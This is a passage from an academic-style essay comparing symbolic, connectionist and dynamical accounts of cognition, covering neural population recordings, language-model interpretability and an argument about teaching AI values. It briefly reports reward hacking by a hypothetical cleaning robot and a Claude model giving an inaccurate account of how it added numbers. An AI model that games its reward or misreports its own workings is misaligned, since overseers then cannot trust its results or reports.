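In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands as people do by watching videos of people, because video does not record touch. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after their fingertips were numbed. He adds that earlier successes in learning from speech and images relied on decades of work on how to record and prepare the data,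 and that nothing comparable exists for touch.

Brooks accuses humanoid companies of leaving out the hard part of handling objects, much as he accused planning researchers in 1991 of leaving out the hard part of perception. Robots that fold laundry and make coffee show that cameras, simple grippers and recorded demonstrations can achieve more than his essay might lead one to expect. They don't refute it, because these tasks demand much less of the fingers than lighting a match does. Figure seems to accept part of his argument, since it has put touch sensors in its robots' fingertips, which Helix 02 uses to pick out single pills.

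### Who set the priorities

Brooks's robots had no written list of goals, but he set their priorities by hand. In his first robot, he chose which commands could override which, how strongly obstacles repelled it, and how long it could sit idle before it started to explore. Those choices were in the wiring, where they were harder to find and change than the goals Shakey's operators typed. Gat's small robots of the period fetched objects reliably through dozens of trials, but nobody could give them a different task without rewriting the control program. The robots of 2025 and 2026 accept new tasks in ordinary words, so their users again state goals in symbols. How the robots carry out those goals, and what they avoid while doing so, depends largely on the examples and feedback their developers chose.

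## Recordings from brains

Van Gelder's hypothesis concerns evolved animals, so robots and simulated agents can support it only indirectly. Testing it on brains requires recordings from many neurons, because one neuron reveals little about how a whole system changes over time. Since about 2012, such recordings have made dynamical descriptions common in neuroscience, although many neuroscientists who use these descriptions do not share the early dynamicists' suspicion of computation and representation.

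### From firing rates to a path

Neurons signal in brief pulses, and researchers count the pulses to get a firing rate. With rates for 100 neurons, the state space has 100 dimensions, and the population's changing activity is a path through it.

Nobody can picture 100 dimensions, but neurons' firing rates tend to vary together. Suppose three neurons fire at 10 + 2x, 20 − x and 5 + 3x pulses a second while x rises from 0 to 5. All three rates change, but the path is a straight line, and x alone gives the position on it. *Principal component analysis* finds such directions in real data. The first component is the direction in which activity varies most, and each later one is the direction, at right angles to those before it, that captures most of the remaining variation. Researchers keep the first few and discard the rest. Like the relative phase in Kelso's finger studies, these components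 summarise many parts in a few numbers. But the method selects for large variation, which need not be what matters for behaviour.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Researchers studying motor cortex, a brain region that controls movement, long asked which feature of a movement each neuron represents, such as direction, speed or force, and their answers conflicted. The dynamical alternative describes how firing rates change over time with the equation dr/dt = f(r) + u, where r is the list of firing rates, f(r) is the effect of the current rates, and u is input from elsewhere. On this view, a neuron may seem tuned to direction or speed only as a by-product of these dynamics. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), this idea was in the literature by 1992 but was difficult to test without population recordings.

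Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, tested it on four monkeys that reached for targets on a screen after a delay in which they could prepare. The team analysed 469 single neurons, plus 364 further recordings from electrode arrays in two of the monkeys. They reduced the activity to six components and searched these for a plane in which the state rotates, as it does in

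dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

Here the state always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so it travels in a circle. At ω = 12 radians per second, close to the value for one monkey, it turns through about 138° in 200 milliseconds.

Activity in motor cortex rotated for about one cycle, although reaching is not rhythmic. It turned the same way for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions, and the activity during preparation set the starting point. The best plane captured 28% of the variation on average, and two or three planes together captured 50–70%. Simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity showed no consistent rotation, and neither did the muscles. Rotations were larger for faster reaches, but no quicker. A model with two rotations, one fast and one slow, reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of at least 0.97. Churchland and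 colleagues called motor cortex an "engine of movement" and hoped to get past the argument over what its neurons represent.

Rotation is weaker evidence than it first appears. Any two signals that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart trace a circle when plotted against each other, whatever produces them. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, got rotations from simulated velocity-tuned neurons just by giving them different delays. But in a stricter test, they shuffled each neuron's responses among the different reaches, and the results favoured the dynamical model. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) proposes waves of activity spreading across the cortex as another source of orderly delays.

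Other results count against the idea that motor cortex runs by itself once a movement starts. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reports rotations in a region that processes sensation from the body, and in limb movements. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, did not find the reaching pattern when monkeys grasped objects. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, studied two people with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor by attempting hand movements while a computer decoded activity in their motor cortex. In movements that lasted about two seconds, the neural state changed quickly at first, then slowed by about 92% and stayed slow while the cursor kept moving. Short and long movements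 began from similar states, so the starting state could not explain the difference between them. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to continuing input, the term u in the equation.

The best recent evidence for the dynamical view comes from *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (Oby, Degenhart, Grigsby and colleagues, 2025), in which monkeys controlled a cursor with their neural activity. The researchers challenged the monkeys to change the usual sequences of that activity, in one case by producing them backwards. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team worked, reports that the monkeys could not do so even with visual feedback and a reward. If the sequences were just a habit, we would expect the monkeys to change them at least a little. The result does not show whether the constraint comes from motor cortex alone or also from other regions, and weeks of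 practice might still alter the sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes only that the dynamics cannot change rapidly.

### Choosing what to ignore

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, applied the approach to a task closer to thought. Two macaques watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the predominant colour, and the macaques answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue. The researchers analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 recordings that mixed signals from several neurons, all from in and around an area of prefrontal cortex that helps to direct the eyes.

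Mante and colleagues found that information about irrelevant motion still reached prefrontal cortex, contrary to a common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant information before that point. Strong irrelevant motion shifted the activity there more than relevant motion of medium strength did, but it hardly affected the choice. Colour followed the same pattern in one monkey, but the other monkey's colour results could not rule out early filtering.

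The team trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find out how such selection might work. They specified the correct output for each trial, and backpropagation set the weights. In each context the trained network had a *line attractor*, a row of resting states. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, but activity pushed along the line stays at its new position, so the network can add up evidence. Each line ended in two ordinary attractors, one for each choice.

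A toy version with two variables shows how the same input can count in one context and not in the other. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it:

dx/dt = ky and dy/dt = −y

A brief input moves the state to (a, b). As y fades to zero, x drifts by kb and comes to rest at a + kb. Suppose motion moves the state to (1, 1), colour moves it to (1, −1), and the cue sets k to 1 or −1.

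| Context | k | Final x after motion | Final x after colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge motion | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge colour | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Both inputs first move x by 1. The return to the line then doubles the effect of the relevant input and cancels the effect of the other. Mante and colleagues found this kind of selection in their much larger network.

The network follows the rule "if the cue is for motion, go by motion", but no part of it stores the rule as a sentence, which makes it a good example of flexible behaviour without a written program. However, the cue reached the network as inputs of 0 or 1, and people decided which answers were correct. The network's motion and colour signals also lasted as long as the dots did, while the monkeys' signals faded earlier. The network shows one way a brain could do the task, and other mechanisms might fit the recordings too.

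The researchers recorded most of the monkeys' neurons in separate sessions and combined the data afterwards, so the paths are averages that no single brain followed on any one trial. Newer work can avoid this averaging. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (2025) compares 40 trained networks with two monkeys, using simultaneous recordings of 573 to 1,023 neurons, and finds that task-related activity keeps changing over time. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found that a phase of rotation follows the steady build-up of evidence, so a single line does not describe the whole decision.

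### A line attractor for aggression

The hypothalamus helps control fighting, mating and feeding. In one part of it, the ventromedial hypothalamus, artificially activating neurons that carry a certain oestrogen receptor makes male mice attack, and silencing them stops natural attacks. But few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks.

In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) fitted a dynamical model to neural population recordings from six male mice as each met an intruder. Activity along one dimension faded far more slowly than along the others, with a time constant of more than 50 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average level was 0.30 when the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 when it attacked. The level stayed high in the pauses between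 attacks, and even after the intruder had gone. When a second intruder arrived, activity briefly left the line attractor and then returned to nearly the same point on it.

This is a leaky approximation to a line attractor, because the activity slowly decays towards rest. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 95% of it remains after a five-second pause and 55% after a minute. The same analysis found no such slow dimension in a nearby region, the medial preoptic area, so the method does not produce line attractors everywhere. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) recovered a similar line with a different model, but used recordings from one of the original mice.

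A slow signal in the hypothalamus could reflect slow input from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this by stimulating chosen neurons with light. The method requires fixing the mouse's head in place, which prevents it from fighting, so the mouse watched other mice fight instead. Watching also moves activity along the line. After the other mice had gone, the researchers stimulated the five neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

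If each pulse adds 1 unit and the time constant is 100 seconds, the activity remaining just before the second, third and fourth pulses should be 0.82, 1.49 and 2.04. With a time constant of 5 seconds, it should be about 0.02 each time. In eight mice, activity along the slow dimension did build up from pulse to pulse, levelling off after the third. Stimulating five neurons from a faster dimension pushed the activity off the line, but it soon returned. When the researchers had first moved the activity along the line, it returned to the new position. Activating neurons unrelated to either dimension had neither effect.

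This is much better evidence for an attractor than a fitted model alone, because the researchers disturbed the neural activity and watched where it went. They also found that exciting one neuron in the slow group tended to excite others in it. The stronger these links were in a given mouse, the more slowly the group's activity faded (r² = 0.87).

The stimulation caused no obvious change in behaviour, so the experiment did not show that moving along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. The evidence for that is less direct. Across 14 mice, Nair and colleagues found that those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt these neurons' receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. According to The Transmitter's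 *Cracking the neural code for emotional states*, the line attractor then failed to form and the mice were less aggressive. But the editing also dampened the neurons' overall activity, so the loss of the attractor may not be what reduced the aggression.

The Transmitter also describes a preprint in which hungry mice entered the line attractor sooner, left it more slowly and attacked sooner than well-fed mice, but starvation eliminated the attractor. In female mice, a similar attractor for sexual arousal forms only during the fertile part of the estrous cycle. The body's condition therefore affects whether the attractor exists, much as a parameter does in a bifurcation.

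These studies are the closest neural evidence that a motivational state can be an attractor. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, suggest that line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of such states more generally. Evidence from other species is still thin. *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila* (2025) reports that stimulating certain neurons for 30 seconds left female fruit flies aggressive for at least ten minutes, although the activity of those neurons did not persist. A lasting state can evidently depend on something other than lasting activity in the cells that start it. *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing* (2026) fitted a model to people's brain activity under threat, and every state in the model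 had an attractor. This is weak evidence about threat in particular, since a linear model without an attractor would usually predict activity that grows without limit.

### Revival or computation

In *The Dynamical Renaissance in Neuroscience*, Favela (2020) sees such work as a revival of the dynamical hypothesis, because dynamical equations had already produced some of neuroscience's great early successes, including the Hodgkin-Huxley model of how a nerve cell fires. Favela extends van Gelder's hypothesis from cognition to the neural systems that realise it and argues, using motor control as the main example, that scientists can understand these systems as dynamical without appealing to representations.

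Many neuroscientists describe the same findings as *computation through dynamics*, meaning that a network computes by moving through its state space. Carnegie Mellon reports that Oby sees a renaissance of this idea. Mante and colleagues write of a "representation of context", and Vinograd and colleagues write of a line that encodes a state. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) argues that a network's collective dynamics can maintain stable representations while its individual cells vary. In *Putting reins on the brain* (2014), Dotov calls for a more radical neuroscience but concedes that neuroscientists have used dynamical methods for decades and that most of those who use them have not become radical as a result.

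Favela's interpretation fits motor cortex best, because the search for what each neuron represents went so badly there. But the activity before a reach depends on which reach follows, so a defender of representation can say that the activity represents that reach. The interpretation fits the prefrontal results less well, because position along the choice axis persists after the dots disappear and predicts where the monkey will look. This comes close to meeting even Beer's strict standard for representation.

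The aggression line is harder to classify. It may track evidence about an opponent, in which case it represents something, or it may be part of the aggressive state itself, in which case "encodes" is misleading. On Bechtel's account, a representation needs something that uses it. David Anderson, who led the hypothalamus studies, told The Transmitter that other neurons must be extracting information from the attractor, but that nobody yet knows which ones or what they extract. Identifying those neurons and what they extract would help settle this case.

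Recordings can refute particular models, as they did with the model in which motion is filtered early, and when combined with stimulation they can show that a circuit holds a state by itself. They cannot settle the general dispute, because dynamics and computation are formally compatible and the two sides disagree about what counts as a representation. The number of neurons needed is also a practical limit. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* estimates that thousands of neurons may be enough to read a variable at one moment, but that predicting the population's path over several seconds may take millions.

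## Language models as evidence about symbols, bodies and dynamics

Language models are networks that learn to continue text, and they match neither the symbolic nor the dynamical view's expectations. They read and write discrete symbols using rules that nobody wrote by hand. Their internal states are lists of continuous quantities, but the models advance in steps, have no body, and are not coupled to anything in real time. This makes them a less clean test of the two views than they might seem, even though researchers can read every number inside them, which is impossible with a brain.

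### One step of generation

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and the numbers serve only as names. Token 500 is no more similar to token 501 than to token 90,000, so this part of the process is symbolic in van Gelder's sense.

The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that training has set. Distances do matter here, because similar vectors usually have similar effects. Nearly all current models are *transformers*, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* compares a token's vector with those of earlier tokens and brings in information from the ones that match best. A small network then processes each vector separately. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only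 Language Models* (2026) writes the combined effect as

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Δₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is a token's vector after l layers, and Δₗ is the change that the next layer adds.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. *Thinking about Thinking* (2025) describes a transformer as converting a sequence in time into a sequence in space, so that the network has access to all the words at once.

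Picking a token discards almost all the continuous detail. If the top score had been 2.1 and the program had picked the same token, the text would be the same. Programs usually keep the earlier vectors to save work, but could recalculate them from the text. So a model needs to carry only a string of symbols from one step to the next.

Van Gelder's test therefore gives different results at different levels. From step to step, the model goes from one string to another, and the time a step takes doesn't affect the output, as in a Turing machine. Within a step, distances between states matter. Below that, a digital chip stores the vectors as binary digits. His hypothesis concerned the highest relevant level, and people can reasonably disagree about which level that is for a language model.

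The text that a language model writes comes close to Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system. Before answering a hard question, current models write out long chains of intermediate results and read them back. If a model writes a program and runs it, the machine also interprets an expression in Newell and Simon's sense. But the model computes each next symbol from learned weights, not from rules that anyone could read.

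### Systematicity

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument that networks like these could not explain thought. It was based on a property of thought they called *systematicity*. In an example from Hummel and Heaton's *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025), anyone who can think that the lion is larger than the monkey can also think that the monkey is larger than the lion. A symbol system explains this easily, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network could learn to handle one and not the other, so its systematicity would be an accident of training. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without systematicity fails as a theory of the mind. If a network does have it, they argued, that is because it implements a symbol system, and the network is then only a theory of the mind's hardware.

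If a network only switches on its units for "lion", "monkey", "larger" and "smaller", it represents "the lion is larger than the monkey" and "the monkey is larger than the lion" identically. Separate units for "lion as the larger one" and "lion as the smaller one" would distinguish the two thoughts, but the network would no longer represent the same lion in both. Hummel and Heaton argue that a symbol system needs *dynamic binding*, which links things temporarily without changing them. In one family of models, the neurons for "lion" and "larger" fire together, and those for "monkey" and "smaller" fire together at other moments.

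Hummel and Heaton think that many animals can bind in this way, but that symbolic thought also requires relations with more than one place and the ability to map one set of relations onto another. With one-place properties alone, 10 elements allow at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If a whole relation can fill a place in another, as in "Mary knows that the nucleus is larger than the electron", the number of combinations has no limit.

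Early tests favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions. Networks that had learned "jump" only by itself almost always failed at "jump twice". But in 2023 they trained a transformer on a long series of puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn could correctly answer that the training produced this ability and the architecture did not guarantee it. But this counts against networks only if people's systematicity comes from their architecture and not from practice, which is part of the dispute.

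Other researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could identify her son only about a third of the time. Models have little trouble reversing such a fact when it is in their prompt. They were therefore more systematic with information in the prompt than with information stored in their weights. Hummel and Heaton make a similar distinction for brains, where fixed bindings store facts in long-term memory but do not by themselves make a symbol system.

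Results reported by 2026 make it very hard to claim that a network cannot do long, exact symbolic work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance at the 2025 world finals in competitive programming, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean rejects a proof if any step is wrong, but it is itself a classical symbol system. When a network proposes steps and a checker tests them, the pair works much as Newell and Simon said all problem solving does, by generating good candidates and testing them.

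Kelly and colleagues also found that models are less reliable on easy questions than these achievements suggest. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, and 100% when one correct answer in several tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all the variants correctly on every try.

Part of this drop is expected, because a model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. At least one of five models had also failed the original version of each question, so the questions are not a representative sample of easy ones. Even so, solving a problem and then failing a close variant is a lapse in systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished a system's abilities from its mistakes in practice, and a model that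 eventually succeeds at every kind of question seems to have the ability. People make mistakes too, though probably different ones.

### Looking inside

If a network can be systematic, it might be implementing a symbol system, which is the other possibility Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. Researchers can examine this by changing a model's internal activity and seeing how its output changes. Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss this kind of evidence in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

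In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The model's encoding of the board therefore meets even Beer's strict standard for representation.

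In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models keep track of which facts belong to which person. After reading that Alice lives in one city and Bob in another, the models they studied appeared to add matching vectors, like tags, to each person and the right city. When the researchers swapped the tags, the models paired each person with the other's city. This is dynamic binding, done by adding vectors instead of by timing. In 1998, Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman had argued against van Gelder that anything that matches and compares must work on discrete packets of information. The binding result weakens that argument because attention compares vectors by degree of similarity, though each vector does belong to a separate token.

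So models have internal parts that function partly like variables and values, but these parts are directions in a continuous space and can overlap and blur. Calling this an implementation of a symbol system stretches the term, because small changes to a vector can degrade a model's behavior gradually, which does not happen to the rules of a classical program. The studies also show that a model can share a human capability but exercise it differently. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its explanation instead described carrying the one, as taught in school.

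The philosopher Klein argues in *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) that this kind of difference is general. Klein thinks human language relies on formats for computation that are richer than a linear sequence, while a transformer supports linear ones at best, so language models are models of their training text and not of human capacities. Klein draws on Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2022), who showed that transformers can find shortcuts through step-by-step processes. For example, if a light switch is either pressed or left alone at each of 1,024 steps, a person might work out whether the light ends up on by following the steps one at a time. A network could combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. Both methods give the right answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which one was used.

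The same caution applies to dismissals. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, say that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't show, without further justification, that they fall short of real cognition. Training rewards models for predicting tokens but doesn't specify the internal process that produces the predictions.

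### Computation as a path

Several recent studies describe a language model's activity in the terms of dynamical systems. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes a *vertical* path, which follows one token's vector up through the layers, from a *horizontal* path, which follows the newest token's vector from one generation step to the next.

On the vertical path, each layer adds a change to the previous vector. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) notes that this has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, and concludes that the layers can be analysed as a continuous path. That works only if the steps are small. For dx/dt = x − x³, starting from 0.5, Euler steps of 0.5 time units give 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, and then settle at 1, as the exact solution does. With steps of 1.2 time units, the values never settle and end up alternating between about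 0.73 and 1.14. A transformer also has no underlying curve to approximate, since nothing lies between one layer and the next. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule of change is different at every step.

The usefulness of the description therefore depends on what researchers find with it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual numbers in the vectors show strong continuity from layer to layer, and that the changes speed up in later layers. Some continuity is expected because each layer adds to the output of the previous one. *Truth as a Trajectory* reports that no ready-made measure of movement works for all models and data, but that a classifier trained on whole paths can accurately tell valid from invalid reasoning. The path evidently contains information about validity, but, as with the neurons in Fitzpatrick's simulated agent, this does not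 show that the model uses it.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) defines, for each layer, the set of states from which the remaining layers will still reach a good prediction. This set is something like a basin of attraction, but it suits a transformer better than an ordinary attractor does, because a transformer stops after a fixed number of layers whether or not its state has settled.

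For the horizontal path, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) records the model's state at the end of each sentence and models its movement as steady drift plus random noise, much as decision field theory models a preference. The paper presents the equation as a tractable approximation, since the state doesn't actually drift continuously between sentence ends. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds that reasoning paths oscillate, with a "coherence" of about −0.4 across all domains and model sizes, and attributes this to the architecture. A negative value suggests that successive steps tend to reverse each other. But the correlation between successive steps is already −0.5 for independent random points, because each point ends one step and begins the next, so the coherence value may be weak evidence about reasoning.

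A study of human readers gives the approach more support. Psychologists often predict reading difficulty from *surprisal*, which measures how improbable a word is in its context. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) adds a measure of how sharply the path of a model's hidden states bends. It fits a straight line to the states for the previous few words, typically three, extends the line by one word, and measures how far away the actual state is. If the states were single numbers, 1, 2 and 3 would predict 4, and an actual state of 6 would give an error of 2. This error predicts people's processing difficulty beyond what surprisal predicts. That fits an older dynamicist theory in which understanding a sentence is a movement through a continuous space. However, the result is a correlation between people's processing difficulty and the states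 of a network built quite differently from a brain.

### Thinking without a body

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, researchers in that tradition hold that the body, or its interactions with the world, either constitutes or contributes to cognition. Language models bear differently on these two claims. If a system without a body can prove theorems, then either the system is not doing anything cognitive or the stronger claim, that having a body is part of what cognition is, is false. Denying that the system is cognitive protects the claim but makes it partly a matter of definition. Mathematics is a hard case for the stronger claim because it relies so heavily on representations of things that no sensor can detect, such as prime numbers.

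The claim that bodies contribute is much safer. *The experiential basis of concepts* presents the embodied view that human concepts grow out of movement and perception, and acknowledges that it is hard to explain how this scales up to abstract thought. Language models learn differently, so their abilities cannot show that children don't develop concepts through movement and perception. *Large Models of What?* (2024) takes an enactive perspective, which ties cognition to an organism's activity, and argues that the similarities between language models and human language learning are slight compared with the differences.

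Language models also depend on bodies indirectly. *Active inference goes to school* describes the worry that models may gain real understanding from "second-hand" information about how embodied people deal with the world. If so, a thinker does not need a body of its own, but nobody has shown that thought could begin without any bodies at all. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that the success of models is evidence that meaning comes from use, and that their lack of a body is partly an advantage, because they can learn much faster from text than from acting.

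Language models' lack of a body might show most clearly in their visual perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions that were chosen for being easy for people and range from reading text to tracking objects.

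Brooks would have expected this pattern, since he held that perception is harder than reasoning. Models might do better if they could look again, as a person counting mugs moves their eyes from one to the next and as Beer's agent scanned a falling object. But the pattern does not show that models need a body, because the problem may also lie in how they turn images into vectors, which engineers could improve without giving them one. The best models' high scores on a single try show that most of these tasks do not strictly require a body.

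### The dynamicists' response

The dynamicists Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025) argue in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* that words act as constraints on what people do together, rather than as labels that must be attached to objects before they mean anything. Because people leave so much structure in text, a suitable learner can pick up part of a community's understanding of the world from it. They therefore reject the common criticism that models handle only the form of language and simulate its meaning. They think models have real, though defective, conceptual abilities, and that agency is a matter of degree.

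Their own criticism is that models are mostly static. Beer holds that a person's behaviour cannot be separated from continual learning and adaptation, whereas a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, and it adapts only within the text it is working on. This contrast still holds for most models. Gregoromichelaki and Mills also wrote that "no substantial creativity and novelty" were possible under the then-current regime, though they accepted that AI could achieve both in principle. They were thinking of systems such as GPT-4, and AI's work in mathematics in 2026 has made that judgement out of date.

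In *What Dynamic Approaches Have Taught Us About Cognition*, the psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi concedes more broadly that neither the dynamical nor the information-processing approach explains how symbolic language use develops from people's continuous interaction with the world. She wants the two descriptions to complement each other. She asks how words become partly *ungrounded*, so that a child can relate them to one another and not only to what is happening around them. A language model starts with relations among words, so it cannot show how a child comes to make them, although it does show how much information they contain.

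Many connectionists thought the dynamicists had come too late. Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas called van Gelder's hypothesis "one battle behind" in the title of their 1998 reply to him. They suggested that if "dynamical" were replaced with "connectionist" throughout his article, it would read like something from about 1990, when networks had already won the argument against hand-written symbols. They also asked what attractors were if not internal representations under a new name.

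French and Thomas were right about which technology would succeed, but they meant recurrent networks and considered the need for recurrence settled. A transformer has no feedback loop within a generation step. Its recurrence comes from outputting a symbol that becomes part of the input to the next step, a design that neither side was recommending in 1998.

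## The argument that values should not be written down as symbols

Engineers have largely stopped writing an agent's knowledge by hand, but they still write down much of what it should aim for, whether as a reward formula, instructions to the people who rate its answers, or a list of principles. In *Dynamic Cognition Applied to Value Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2021, first posted in 2020), Corrêa and de Oliveira, two philosophers in Brazil, used the dynamical critique to question this practice too. They suggested that researchers struggle to give machines human values because they express those values as representations, and that Beer's situated embodied dynamics might offer a better approach.

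### The argument and its premises

The article doesn't number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine will not come to share our values just by becoming intelligent, so somebody has to give it values.
2. Attempts to do this fail where representations of values and goals lose their meaning or the machine misinterprets them.
3. Rule-based programs and trained networks both have this fault.
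4. Human involvement with the world does not consist of manipulating representations.
5. Researchers should therefore look for a way of teaching values in a theory that treats brain, body and environment as one dynamical system.

The first premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Corrêa and de Oliveira compare it to David Hume's observation that statements about what is do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be.

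For the second premise, they describe a cleaning robot whose reward is the amount of dirt it sucks up. If the robot earns a point per gram and an office contains 100 grams of dirt, cleaning the office once earns 100 points. Emptying the container onto the floor and sucking the dirt up again every ten minutes earns 4,800 points in an eight-hour night. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

The third premise rests partly on a famous anecdote, possibly apocryphal, about a network trained to spot military vehicles among trees. It did very well on its training photographs and badly on new ones. The photographs with vehicles were all taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect brightness. Corrêa and de Oliveira fear that a network learning values could likewise pick up an accidental feature of its training data. They also reject inverse reinforcement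 learning, because it may treat human errors and biases as goals.

These examples show that a machine can satisfy a specification without doing what its designer intended, but they don't show that representation caused the failure. The robot interprets its reward formula correctly, but the formula is a bad measure of cleanliness. The photographs fitted both "vehicle" and "sunny", and nothing in the training indicated which one mattered. In both cases the designer supplied a score or a set of examples that fitted more than one aim.

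The failure in the vehicle story can also occur in a dynamical agent. Fitzpatrick's version of Beer's circle-catcher, which is the kind of system Corrêa and de Oliveira recommend, learned to tell objects apart by width instead of shape.

### Dreyfus on rules and concern

The fourth premise comes from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s and drew on Martin Heidegger's account of everyday life. Dreyfus argued that a rule cannot determine when it applies. "Keep your promises unless something more important comes up" is useful only to someone who can already tell what is important. A programmer can add rules about importance, but those rules need interpreting too.

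Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also described how people acquire skills. A learner driver may change gear at a particular speed because an instructor said so, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the state of the road without consulting a rule. On this view, a considerate person likewise notices that a friend is upset and responds, without deducing what to do from a principle. Things matter to people in this way because people have bodies, needs and an upbringing. Corrêa and de Oliveira add Dreyfus's argument that nobody can copy the world into a mind, since the world is infinitely complex and we are finite.

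This is a good argument against trying to make an agent behave well by giving it enough rules. It is much weaker against trained networks, which don't follow written rules either. Current language models can usually tell a rude reply from a blunt one in context, though they have no body and nobody gave them a definition of rudeness. Dreyfus might have answered that nothing matters to them. That may be true, but it is a different objection from saying that they cannot apply the word "rude".

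Dreyfus's view also makes the alternative look hard to build. He thought a machine would need something very like a human body, with human needs and a human culture, before things could matter to it as they do to us, and he doubted that anyone could program this. Corrêa and de Oliveira likewise mention that an AI might need a humanlike design to understand human concepts.

They explicitly reject *anti-representationalism*, the view that minds do without representations, because people constantly use representations in language, writing and music. Their doubts are about the role of representations in goals and values. They expect a complete theory of cognition to draw on symbolism, connectionism and dynamics, and regard all three as frameworks that nobody can prove or refute.

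The article does not propose a mechanism or report an experiment. It does not specify which quantities would make up an agent's values, how the agent's surroundings would change them, or how anyone could check the result. It argues mainly by elimination that dynamics deserves a try because symbols and networks have failed. That is a reasonable motive for research, but it is not evidence that a dynamical approach would succeed.

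### From embodied agents to language models

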